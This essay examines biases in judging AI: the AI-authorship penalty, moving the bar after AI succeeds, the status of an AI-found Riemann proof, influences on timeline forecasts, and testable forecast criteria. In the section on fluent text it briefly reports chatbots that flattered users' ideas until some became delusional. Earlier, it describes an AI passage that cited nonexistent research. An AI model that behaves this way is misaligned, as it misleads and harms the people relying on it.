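In four experiments with 1,708 participants, Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023, *Defending humankind*) found that people liked the same artwork less when it was labelled as made by AI. The drop was larger among those who believed more strongly that only humans can be creative. The researchers interpret this as people defending their worldview, since artistic creativity is one of the last things people could claim as uniquely human.

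Their reading is plausible, but an ordinary prior belief would produce the same pattern. Someone who believes that machines can't create will expect little from a machine's painting, and expectations affect what people see in an ambiguous picture. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the threat while holding the belief constant.

*The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation* (Malecki et al., 2025) provides some evidence against the threat account. The AI label again lowered appreciation, but it had no significant effect on how threatening people found AI. If people were rating the art lower to defend themselves, one might have expected the label to make them feel more threatened. However, people might defend themselves so well that they never report the threat, which makes the account hard to refute. Among people who saw art with the AI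 label, those who appreciated it more also saw AI as less of a threat to practical interests, though this is only a correlation.

The penalty is well established for art, but mostly small. De Rooij's meta-analysis, *Bias against artificial intelligence in visual art*, used 191 effect sizes from experiments published between January 2017 and September 2024, according to PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep*. The pooled effect is small for what viewers perceive, such as colour and brightness, and for their emotions and liking. It is moderate for what they think the work means and what skill or intention they see in it. The estimate for perception is based on only six studies, compared with 27 for emotion and 26 for meaning.

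Fiction shows a similar penalty. Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), found that people rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI had written it or helped to write it. *The authenticity penalty*, an article on the research, reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants, and a significant negative effect in 14 of the experiments. The penalty persisted when the researchers tried several remedies that earlier work had suggested. They traced it to people finding the writing less authentic when they thought AI was involved.

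A reader can value authenticity without being wrong about AI. Someone reading a story about grief may care whether its author ever grieved, just as a collector cares whether Vermeer painted a picture attributed to him. Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, found something similar when they asked 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people to evaluate slogans for public health campaigns. They credited identical slogans either to an AI system or to a human professional, and participants found the task less meaningful when they thought the slogans came from AI. This finding is about their experience of the task, so they could consistently think the slogans were excellent.

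The penalty may disappear where the maker matters less. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* describes a survey of more than 1,500 people who read AI-generated messages about policy, such as whether colleges may pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human expert had, and some nothing about the author. The labels changed who people thought had written the message, but didn't significantly change how persuasive it was. This suggests that people don't discount everything a machine produces, though it is a single study and it measured persuasion rather than ratings of quality.

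### Opinions about AI and ratings of its logic

Logic ought to be a clearer test than art, because an argument is equally valid whoever wrote it. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave 129 students in China two passages on the lack of critical thinking among Chinese children. Baidu's chatbot, Wenxin Yiyan, wrote one, and a student wrote the other. The AI passage was clearly structured but contained little reasoning, and it cited research that didn't exist. The student's passage was lively and full of familiar examples, but opinionated and poorly argued.

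Nobody told the participants which passage was the AI's and which was the student's, but at least 90% guessed correctly. The 80 undergraduates, who had just heard a half-hour lecture on logical argument, gave the AI passage an average of 3.46 out of 5 and the student's 3.78. The 49 master's students, who had no lecture, gave them 3.56 and 4.20. The lecture may have narrowed the gap, although the groups also differed in education and courses.

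In explaining their preferences, participants who preferred the student's passage dismissed the AI's clear structure as illogical and saw the student's digressions as coherent. Those who preferred the AI passage mistook its invented research for real evidence. Participants who gave the two passages equal marks were more likely to mention faults in both. One wrote, "Oops, the first one was written by AI, but I prefer the first one."

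In a second study, 233 volunteers rated the same passages and answered 23 questions about AI writing. Their opinion of AI's logic was a better predictor of which passage they preferred than their opinion of its style or creativity, and Cun and colleagues conclude that existing opinions shaped the ratings. That conclusion is shaky. Participants in the first study described their views of AI only after rating the passages, and if the second study used the same order, reading a weak AI passage could have lowered their opinion of AI's logic. The printed averages also contradict the conclusion, since those who preferred the AI passage had a lower opinion of AI's logic (3.46 out of 6) than those who preferred the student's (3.76). Perhaps someone swapped the labels in the table. The study used only one pair of passages and no random assignment, so it is best treated as an illustration.

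None of these researchers asked participants to forecast anything. Someone might mark down a poem labelled as AI-written and still expect human-level AI by 2030. A bias in ratings could plausibly carry over to forecasts, since people base forecasts partly on how good they think current systems are, but this needs its own experiment. Researchers could randomly assign some people to read that AI threatens something they value, show everyone the same test results, and ask for the probability that a system will pass a specified harder test by a given date. After that date, they could score the answers.

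### When moving the bar is justified

People usually defend moving the bar by saying that nobody knows what a task requires until something has done it. *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, uses chess as an example. Hofstadter once believed that playing chess well required general intelligence, which was reasonable while the only good players were people. Then programmers built machines that played well by searching through possible moves. Similarly, almost anyone would once have said that acing the AP Biology exam, which American students take for college credit, required substantial reasoning. GPT-4 seemed to do it with shallow reasoning and an enormous store of knowledge.

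Driverless cars show how hidden requirements emerge one after another. A car had to stay in its lane before it could encounter blowing rubbish, and it had to cope with rubbish before it could drive far enough to encounter fire crews. By the time the essay appeared, driverless cars had covered millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, yet one had still stopped in wet concrete. Someone who then decided that driving was harder than they had thought was responding to evidence about driving.

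People can use this argument to explain away any success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before the biology exam you gave a system with general reasoning a 0.9 chance of passing and one without it a 0.1 chance. A pass is then nine times as likely if the system has general reasoning, and should make you more confident that it does. Afterwards you decide that a system without general reasoning had a 0.6 chance all along, which makes a pass only 1.5 times as likely if the system has it. You may have good grounds for this change, for instance if the system fails when someone puts the same biology into an unfamiliar setting. But if your only ground is that the system passed, you could make the same change after any pass, so no exam could change your mind.

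A good reason for moving the bar should therefore come with a prediction of where AI will fail next. *The AI Progress Paradox* did this well. It argued that success on the benchmarks of the time told us little about longer work, because they consisted of tasks that a new employee could do in the first five minutes on the job, without context or revision. Now that models can finish week-long tasks, that reason for discounting AI's successes no longer holds, and anyone who relied on it should have raised their estimate of AI as the tasks grew longer.

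*Summits and Goalposts* draws a similar test from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who distinguished progressive research programmes from degenerating ones. Newton's theory was progressive. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated its position and found Neptune there. Earth-centred Ptolemaic astronomy was degenerating, because its followers kept adding small circles to the planets' orbits to fit old observations, without predicting anything new. On this view, you may revise your standard for intelligence after a machine meets it, provided the new standard leads to predictions that could turn out wrong.

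The essay's example is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests based on François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. After OpenAI's o3 model scored about 80% on the first version in late 2024, Chollet and his colleagues released a harder one. In March 2026 they released a third, which tests exploration and planning in interactive environments. They stated each target before any machine reached it, so passing an earlier test still counts after a harder one is released.

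However, designers who choose tasks that current models fail will see low scores at first. Those scores mostly reflect the choice of tasks, so how quickly they rise afterwards is more informative. Models scored under 1% on the third version at launch. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anyone who cited the launch scores as evidence that models can't explore or plan should withdraw that evidence.

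People sometimes discover a standard they had been using without knowing it. *Summits and Goalposts* describes a university seminar on whether a chatbot can be a friend. One student had close friends they knew only through text, and realised they had always expected to meet these friends if either travelled near the other, and would have been hurt if a friend had come to a nearby town and said nothing. Nobody had stated this standard before chatbots made the question pressing, but it had already affected how the student treated people. So when a standard appears only after a machine succeeds, it is worth looking at what people did earlier as well as what they said.

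### Whether an unreadable proof is a proof

Mathematicians had to face this problem in autumn 2026. On 6 October OpenAI released more than 350 AI-generated findings. Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, said of one proof that a human who had done it would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked" (The Straits Times, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, 2026). The Fields Medal is among the highest honours in mathematics. Some of the other papers later needed correction or withdrawal. The Riemann proof followed, and no human had read it in full. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

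De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians should want more from a proof than formal correctness. A proof, they say, is special because it gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. In principle, a mathematician can work through it alone. Proofs have been able to do this because people could understand them and share the ideas in them. Human proofs have gaps and small mistakes, but on the standard view they still justify their conclusions because someone could turn them into complete formal proofs. Many mathematicians therefore regard formal proof as the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of AI formalisations may lead mathematicians to a new ideal, in which a proof must also be intelligible.

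The definition that Nesterov (2026) quotes in *Can AI truly prove anything?* supports the opposite view. About a century ago, the mathematician David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. This definition doesn't require understanding, so 17 million lines of correct Lean code qualify as a proof. Nesterov was writing in September, before the Riemann result, so he can't have chosen the definition to suit it. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can also check the code without taking Alpöge's word for it, although they would have to trust the checking software.

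A good way to test the stricter standard is to apply it to human work. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which took dozens of mathematicians decades, is too long for almost anyone to know in full. But different specialists understand different parts and can explain them to one another, so it arguably meets De Toffoli and Duede's standard. If it didn't, that would suggest they had chosen the standard to exclude machines. When Alpöge released the Lean code, nobody had this kind of understanding of it.

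There is also direct evidence that the standard predates the result. Before Alpöge's announcement, the makers of 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics video channel, asked a group of mathematicians and others how they would feel about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean had verified but humans couldn't understand. *¿Una prueba matemática que sólo una máquina entiende es una prueba?* (Wicho, 2026) summarises their answers. Jordan Ellenberg said that it would not be a proof of the Riemann hypothesis if nobody understood it. Terence Tao expected disappointment at how little such a proof would advance understanding. Kontorovich thought it would be a great advance but not a victory. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, would be delighted, and thought people could make progress by trying to understand the proof piece by piece.

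Ellenberg can therefore hold the same position now without having changed his standard. The standard is even older than that. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in the 1970s with a computer that checked well over a thousand cases, some mathematicians made similar complaints, although AI had not yet given them a reason to fear for their profession.

Understanding was a sincere ideal among mathematicians, but the profession gave most of its honours to people who proved results first. In an essay that McBurnett discusses, Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch describe an "ownership culture" in which people compete to be first to prove a theorem and the winner gains lasting fame. William Thurston had already described explaining and teaching as "non-credit-producing". The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis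 but has no comparable prize for the best explanation of it.

For most of history the conflict hardly mattered, because the person who found a proof nearly always understood it, and a prize for one usually rewarded both. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) compares mathematicians to someone who is both the telescope and the astronomer. Now that AI can supply a proof without the understanding, mathematicians have to decide how much each is worth. In a lecture in summer 2026, Tao urged them to put less emphasis on being first and more on digesting proofs, because proofs were about to become abundant. This does change the standard for judging mathematical work, but Tao said so openly and gave a reason that doesn't depend on belittling AI. Arithmetic lost some of its prestige to calculators in much the same way.

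So De Toffoli and Duede's standard survives the charge that they invented it after the event. But Claude's result still matters as a measure of AI, because Claude settled whether the hypothesis is true, which nobody had managed before. That holds whether or not the result deserves the name "proof". As an explanation, the original code was close to worthless, and a fair assessment would record both facts. In their introduction to the article, the editors go much further and conclude that "mathematics is not under threat after all". A definition of proof can't support that forecast, because it has no bearing on how many mathematicians universities will hire or whether AI will learn to explain its results.

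Complaints about a proof's length need the same care. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge's figure of 250,000 pages for a written version was a joke and that the real figure is 60,000. He contrasts this with a rival proof by a human, Alessandro Masullo, which runs to less than 1,000 pages. But McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their AI agents have since translated Masullo's paper into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the argument relies on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so the paper, though far easier to read, didn't prove the theorem.

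The objection that nobody can understand the Riemann proof may not last either. Within days, researchers at Anthropic working with Claude had rewritten it in about 300,000 lines, and Rubinstein's checks cover a version of only 76,000 lines. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account that states which steps are still taken on trust. Tao considers AI's record on explaining mathematics "decidedly mixed", because it tends to dwell on trivialities and hurry past the interesting parts. Mathematicians who think understanding is what counts could say now what would satisfy them, such as a graduate seminar working through an account and reconstructing the main argument without notes. If an AI-written account then meets that standard, they should give AI the credit they have withheld.

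Yates, whose own career in mathematics is at stake, has already credited AI with the discovery. He calls the proof mathematics' "Move 37" moment, after a move AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 that commentators at first thought was a mistake.

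## Recognising when hope, fear or interest makes you overrate AI

The translator who dreads machine-written novels also hopes AI will help cure her father, so she has a reason to overrate it. Other people overrate AI because they fear it, their friends all expect human-level AI soon, their income depends on it, or a chatbot has just talked to them like an old friend. These influences affect reasoning in different ways, so each needs its own check.

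### Hope of rescue

Advanced AI might cure diseases, take over dull work or, in the most ambitious hopes, let people escape death. Anyone who badly wants these benefits needs them to arrive in time. The translator might move her forecast for human-level AI earlier when an AI-designed drug enters a trial, but leave it unchanged when the drug fails. She can check for this bias by working out which year would be too late to help her father. If her forecast falls just before that year, she should be suspicious. She can also ask whether she would keep the same date if he recovered tomorrow.

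Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, turned this suspicion into a general law in 2007. He had heard that Pattie Maes of MIT once collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds into computers, and found that each date matched the year the predictor would turn seventy. Kelly proposed that people tend to predict that exciting technologies will arrive at the last moment when they could still benefit, and called this the Maes–Garreau law. He had only a second-hand account of Maes's findings, and nobody kept the data.

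In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the law on predictions of human-level AI. They compared the predicted date with the predictor's expected date of death for the 55 predictions where they could estimate the latter. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death, before or after, so they rejected the law.

*The Maes-Garreau Law*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, reports a second test on a later version of the same data. If the law held, a thirty-year-old would expect AI in about fifty years and a seventy-year-old in about ten, so age and predicted wait would have a strong negative correlation. The correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

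These tests count against one narrow form of wishful thinking. Someone who hopes for AI may want it in five years rather than just before they die. The law could also still hold for uploading, which might directly save people from death in a way that human-level AI wouldn't. AI Impacts suggests testing more broadly whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner.

A spring 2026 survey from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) offers a rough version of that test. LEAP regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) and members of the public about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over twenty years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public.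 The median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. So the more hopeful a group was, the sooner it expected AI to reach this level. But the groups also differ in knowledge and forecasting skill, and three groups are too few to tell whether hope or these differences explain the pattern. Comparing individuals within each group would be a much better test.

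### Fear and vivid stories

Fear can also make AI seem closer. A detailed story in which AI escapes control, copies itself and seizes power can feel more likely than the general claim that AI is dangerous, although every added detail makes the story less probable. If a story has five steps, and each has a probability of 0.8 once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of about 0.33.

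The forecaster Nuño Sempere worries about such chains of steps in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*. He recalls meeting someone who gave a 96% probability to AI doom by 2070, but whose confidence in other judgements didn't match how often they were right. Sempere himself put doom at about 10%. People who give high numbers often reply that AI could cause disaster by many different routes, so a low probability for one route doesn't show that the total is low. That is a fair point, but they still need to estimate the other routes.

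Fear can make people expect powerful AI sooner, even without evidence about how fast the field is progressing. Sempere accepts that an arbitrarily powerful AI would be dangerous, and that if the field keeps improving, it will eventually produce systems far more capable than people. But neither claim implies a date. A frightened reader can test whether an argument supports a near date, such as 2028, by replacing that date with 2060 throughout. If the argument works equally well, it gives no reason to prefer the earlier date, which must have come from somewhere else.

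### A decisive moment, and a group that expects one

Many people would like to live at a decisive moment in history because it would make their own choices matter more. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran workshops on clear thinking, and some of its members worried about AI. Sempere quotes a co-founder, who later left, as saying that CFAR "always fetishized the end of the world" and used that story to make itself seem important. This is one person's view, and Sempere warns that his own bad experiences at a related summer camp may not generalise.

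One way to check for this wish is to imagine reading convincing evidence that human-level AI is forty years away. Someone who fears AI should be relieved. If they feel let down instead, they were probably getting something out of expecting AI soon.

Belonging to a group that expects AI soon affects which arguments a person hears. Sempere points out that a small, intelligent community has spent years building the case that advanced AI is near and dangerous, while no comparable community has worked on the case against, because people who find the idea silly usually move on to other things. His fellow forecasters compare this with religious apologetics, in which a doubter with one afternoon to prepare debates someone who has been answering objections for twenty years. The doubter will probably lose whichever side is right, so losing is weaker evidence against the doubter's view than it feels.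 But being better prepared doesn't make a group wrong, as full-time defenders of evolution also tend to beat casual creationists.

Sempere also noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often come to think AI is riskier. He suspects social pressure, because separating people from their usual surroundings makes them more open to both true and false ideas. They may also have learned something, since several leading AI companies are there. Someone who has changed their mind after such a move can try explaining why in a letter to a sceptical friend at home. The friend can judge any result or argument in it. If the letter mostly repeats the opinions of clever people, it is also worth checking how many of them got the idea from the same source.

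### Money and careers

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, argued in 2019 that short timelines attract funding. A founder who expects human-level AI in five years can offer investors more than one who expects it in fifty, so people have an incentive to predict early dates. This can distort public debate even if nobody lies, because optimists may find it easier to raise money and then have more staff and more opportunities to speak.

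Taylor called the pattern a scam, which annoyed people who thought they were reporting their honest beliefs. Some replied that many advocates of short timelines worked for nonprofits or universities and had no AI to sell. But think tanks and universities sell advice, and their advice is worth more if a powerful technology is about to arrive. A better reply is that self-interest could explain long timelines too. Researchers who remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after failed promises, had good professional reasons to sound cautious.

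So Taylor identified a real incentive but didn't measure how much it changes anyone's beliefs. Anyone who ignored AI in 2019 because of that incentive would, by 2026, have been badly surprised.

She also objected to people who gave short timelines but kept their reasons secret. Her critics had a point here too, because someone who thinks combining two techniques would produce human-level AI might reasonably not want to publish the idea. They could still publish their forecast and say roughly how much of it depends on reasons they are withholding, so that readers could discount that part.

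A predicted date can also help a researcher's career without directly bringing in money. A forecast that AI is about twenty years away implies that the researcher's work matters now, and nobody can show that the forecast was wrong until the researcher is near retirement. Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions of 15 to 25 years were especially common. They also reported that experts' dates were similar to everyone else's, but *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that this finding came from a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala now accept this.

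When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those from people working specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people outside AI who were not futurists. One would expect this if careers affected forecasts, since AGI researchers gain most from a date in that range. The samples are small, though, and AGI researchers may just have shared the same evidence. The error doesn't affect the lifetime test, which didn't use the faulty column.

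Anyone whose job depends on AI can write down privately when they expect human-level AI before preparing a public forecast. Any gap between the two dates shows how much of the public one is salesmanship. If the dates match, they can ask whether they would keep their job if human-level AI were expected fifteen years later. If they wouldn't, they should ask a friend with nothing at stake to go through their reasons for the date.

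Even when every forecaster is honest, readers hear more early dates than late ones. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives the example of ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect AI before 2050 will mention it, so a reader who collected the dates from all ten books would conclude that everyone expects AI by 2050.

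### Fluent text

Until recently, only people could answer an unexpected question in good prose, so people readily see a mind behind such writing. Even ELIZA could give this impression, and modern chatbots do it much better.

Sigal Samuel's *Vox* essay *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* describes chatbots that supported users' unrealistic ideas until some of the users became delusional, believing for example that they were messiahs or had discovered a new kind of mathematics. The essay doesn't estimate how often this happens, and most users never experience anything so extreme. In a milder case, someone might have a moving conversation with a chatbot and then expect human-level AI two years sooner, although nothing in the conversation showed whether the chatbot could do a week of accounting.

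Fluent writing is evidence of how well a system writes, but people make a mistake when they treat it as evidence about tasks they haven't seen the system do. One sign of this mistake is that their estimate of the system rose after a conversation in which they checked nothing. They can test for flattery by giving the chatbot a plan they know is bad, presenting it as their own, and seeing whether the praise continues. Someone whose chatbot claims a mathematical breakthrough can ask for the proof in Lean and have a mathematician confirm that the code states the intended theorem.

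### The charge of millennialism

Critics often say that belief in imminent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is a religion in disguise. They compare it with millennialism, the belief that a total transformation of the world is near and will bring paradise, destruction or both. The resemblance is clear, since believers expect superintelligence to arrive in their lifetimes and either save or kill everyone, depending on what a small number of people do now.

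internetofbugs, in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, makes the charge bluntly. It holds that no evidence could change the believers' predictions, because they just move the date and insist that they were right. Its example is "AI 2027", a 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. The forecasters behind it later admitted that their own timelines had been longer than 2027 when they published, and had since become a bit longer still.

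But changing a date can be good forecasting. Forecasters who follow the evidence should move their dates in both directions, while people protecting a prophecy usually postpone it after it fails. The AI 2027 group has moved its dates both ways, and in November 2026 it made them sharply earlier, mainly because it estimated that AI was already speeding up research at one company. That estimate is open to dispute, but it is an empirical claim. Anyone worried that their own belief has become a prophecy can write down now what they would have to see by the end of next year to move their date five years later.

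A belief can resemble religion and still be true. In 1939, a warning that physicists might soon build a bomb able to destroy a city would have sounded like prophecy. But people enjoy repeating stories about the end of the world whether or not they are true, so a story's popularity is poor evidence for it. The resemblance to religion is therefore a reason to give less weight to how many people believe superintelligence is imminent, but not to measured results, such as the length of task that models can complete.

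In her essay, Samuel describes reading the case that superintelligence would kill everyone and the case that AI is a normal technology, and finding it hard to consider both seriously at once. She compares them to the drawing that can look like a rabbit or a duck, but never both together. Each view's assumptions, evidence and values support one another, so a faulty part is hard to spot from outside. A reader who notices that every new fact fits their view perfectly can pick one part of it, such as how quickly AI will improve at physical work, and check what the other side expects.

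The fear of sounding foolish pushes people towards underrating AI. A professor who tells colleagues that human-level AI is fifty years away risks little, while one who says three years may be ridiculed. People who predict human extinction have even less to gain, because they will be embarrassed if they are wrong and dead if they are right. Nobody has measured whether this fear is a stronger influence than the appeal of an exciting story, so a forecaster can't calculate the net effect of the two biases.

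### Why company leaders expect AI sooner

The leaders of the main AI companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI much sooner than most experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) puts the leaders' forecasts at 2026 to 2029. In the panel's spring 2026 survey, the median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it to be in 2050.

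Definitions explain part of this gap of more than twenty years. The panel defines AGI as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could do nearly all skilled cognitive work and still not meet that definition because it cost too much or was poor at one profession.

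Financial interest might explain some of the rest. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist*'s suspicion that some of the grandest claims come "with at least one eye on marketing". But Murphy and colleagues found that differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy experts were small and rarely statistically significant. If a financial stake had a large effect on forecasts, industry professionals should expect faster progress than professors do.

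That finding is weaker than it looks, because only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked for one of five leading AI companies. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, also found that groups differed much less from one another than members of the same group did. But their study included just 27 people from AI companies, whom they combined with 25 policy researchers for most analyses. They invited 4,866 experts of all kinds, and about 3% completed the survey. Neither study shows what someone with a fortune in AI shares believes, and a chief executive has far more at stake than a typical engineer.

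Inside knowledge could also explain the gap. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that company leaders see the next generation of systems before anyone else, and that they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. Events in 2026 support the idea that the experts underestimated the pace of progress. In 2025 the median panelist gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, and a quarter of the experts put it below 30%. Alpöge and Claude proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

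The panel's views have also moved closer to the leaders'. The panel rates AI's expected impact on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium. Over nine months the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. We would expect this rise if the leaders had known something early, but hype could also have caused it.

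The third explanation is selection. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are probably more likely to join the companies developing them. Selection could produce the gap even if nobody learned anything or changed their mind after joining. It should be strongest among founders, because hardly anyone starts a company to build AGI if they think it is a century away.

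An earlier attempt to separate the three explanations failed. *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) compared public predictions made since 2000 and found that the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI eighteen years sooner than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. Grace worked out how the predictions should look on a graph under each explanation. If AGI researchers were overconfident about their own projects, their predicted waiting times might all be shorter by the same proportion. Selection would make their dates look like the early part of the other researchers' range. Expertise might rule out certain dates or narrow the spread. But all three would produce similar curves, and all roughly fitted the data.

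Even so, Grace found it hard to imagine that selection played no part. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that it could account for a difference of up to about two decades between the forecasts of AGI researchers and those of other AI researchers, but notes that some of this may be due to expertise.

Records of when people formed their views would help more than another graph. An engineer who expected AGI by 2030 before joining a company is a case of selection. One who shortened their timeline after joining may have learned something or acquired a stake, and it would help to know whether they kept the new date after leaving and selling their shares. Until someone collects such records, the gap doesn't show that the leaders are speaking out of self-interest, or that they know best. Selection almost certainly explains part of it, and the events of 2026 make inside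 knowledge harder to dismiss. Self-interest most plausibly explains what leaders say in public. But an executive who predicts 2027 will be embarrassed quickly if wrong, unlike one who predicts AGI in twenty years.

### Lifland's list

In 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland published a list of his own reasons for doubting that AI posed a large risk in the near future. He classed a reason as justified if it ought to change his credence in AI risk or his timelines, and as unjustified if it shouldn't. He called the sorting tentative. Some of his entries were as follows:

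| Reason for doubt | His verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| He enjoyed disagreeing with his own community | Unjustified | A view can be fun to defend and still be wrong |
| He wanted children, and hated to think that AI might be what killed them | Unjustified | A painful conclusion can be true |
| He found the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading voice on AI risk, hard to get through | Unjustified | The style doesn't weaken the arguments |
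| Many intelligent people disagreed | Possibly justified | They may know something, though one eventually has to take a stand |
| Predictions about technology are often too early | Possibly justified | Some have also been too late |
| The story resembled a religion | Possibly justified | Successful start-ups can resemble cults too |

Lifland's most useful entry is about his suspicion of people who worried about AI. If they were AI experts, he thought it too convenient that they had found their own subject to be the most important in the world, and if they weren't, he thought they didn't know enough. He realised that this gave him an excuse to dismiss anyone who was worried, and decided to give the suspicion little weight. A reader then pointed out that experts and novices might both be drawn to AI because it is exciting, and Lifland added that to the post.

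His method has a serious limitation because he listed only reasons to doubt AI risk, so crossing out the bad ones could only make him more worried. He did mention one influence in the other direction, that he had liked machine learning before he heard the arguments about risk. But he didn't make a matching list of reasons he might want to believe in AI risk, such as the approval of colleagues or the appeal of important work.

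Lifland later co-wrote "AI 2027". Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that his median date for AGI was at one point around 2031. It also found that people expecting human-level AI by 2030 had predicted 2025's progress about as well as everyone else. The list may have helped him set aside excuses and see the evidence more clearly, or it may have removed the doubts that were keeping him from agreeing with his friends. His later career fits both accounts. If he repeated the exercise today, he would need a second list, of reasons for expecting AI soon. It would have to include his part in writing a famous scenario with a year in its title, a reason he didn't have in 2022.

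## Fixing the test in advance and grading people and machines alike

Someone who has made both of Lifland's lists knows which way they are likely to lean. They still need a claim that events could prove wrong, and "AI is nearly human-level" is not one. It has no date, and people can stretch "nearly" and "human-level" to fit almost any result. An enthusiast could repeat it and a sceptic could deny it every year for twenty years without either having to admit a mistake.

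The claim becomes testable once it has a date, a threshold and a resolution criterion, the written rule for deciding whether a forecast came true. One version might read, "By 31 December 2028, an AI system sold to the public will complete at least 80 of 100 office assignments to a standard that experienced reviewers accept. An outsider will pick the assignments at random from work that ten accounting, law and publishing firms finished in 2027, and each will be one that took a skilled person about a week."

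This version still doesn't say how many attempts the system gets, whether a person may correct it halfway through, or what happens if nobody pays for the trial. A good criterion specifies these rules before anyone knows the result, for instance by making the forecast void if nobody runs the trial. The threshold of 80 also needs a justification. If skilled staff did the same assignments and satisfied the reviewers only 70 times, a machine that satisfied them 75 times would fail the test despite doing better than the staff.

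The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, set the threshold for its 2026 contest at 85% of a private set of puzzles, solved within limits on computing (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams met it, the best with 91.25%. The previous year's winner had solved about 24%. Because the threshold was fixed in advance, it is clear that those teams passed, even if people still disagree about what the puzzles measure.

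### Definitions as tests

Forecasts of "AGI" are hard to compare because forecasters define it differently. The LEAP expert panel's definition compares a system with professionals in every desk job. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" to mean an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. He has suggested testing a system on a broad set of these tasks and, if it passes, having a team look for any it fails.

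Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the company with Legg and runs it, would require AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities, including the rarest. As one test, he has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

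| Definition | Standard of comparison | What would count as success | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP panel | The 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Outperforming that professional on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | A system that is weak in one occupation, too expensive or not on sale |
| Legg's minimal AGI | A typical person | Doing every kind of cognitive task that people can typically do | A brilliant mathematician that fails at something most people find easy |
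| Hassabis | The full human range, including great scientists | Matching all human cognitive abilities, including the invention of deep theories | A system that solves set problems but originates nothing on that scale |
| ARC Prize | A human learner | Learning any skill a person can learn, with no more experience | A system that needs far more practice than a person |

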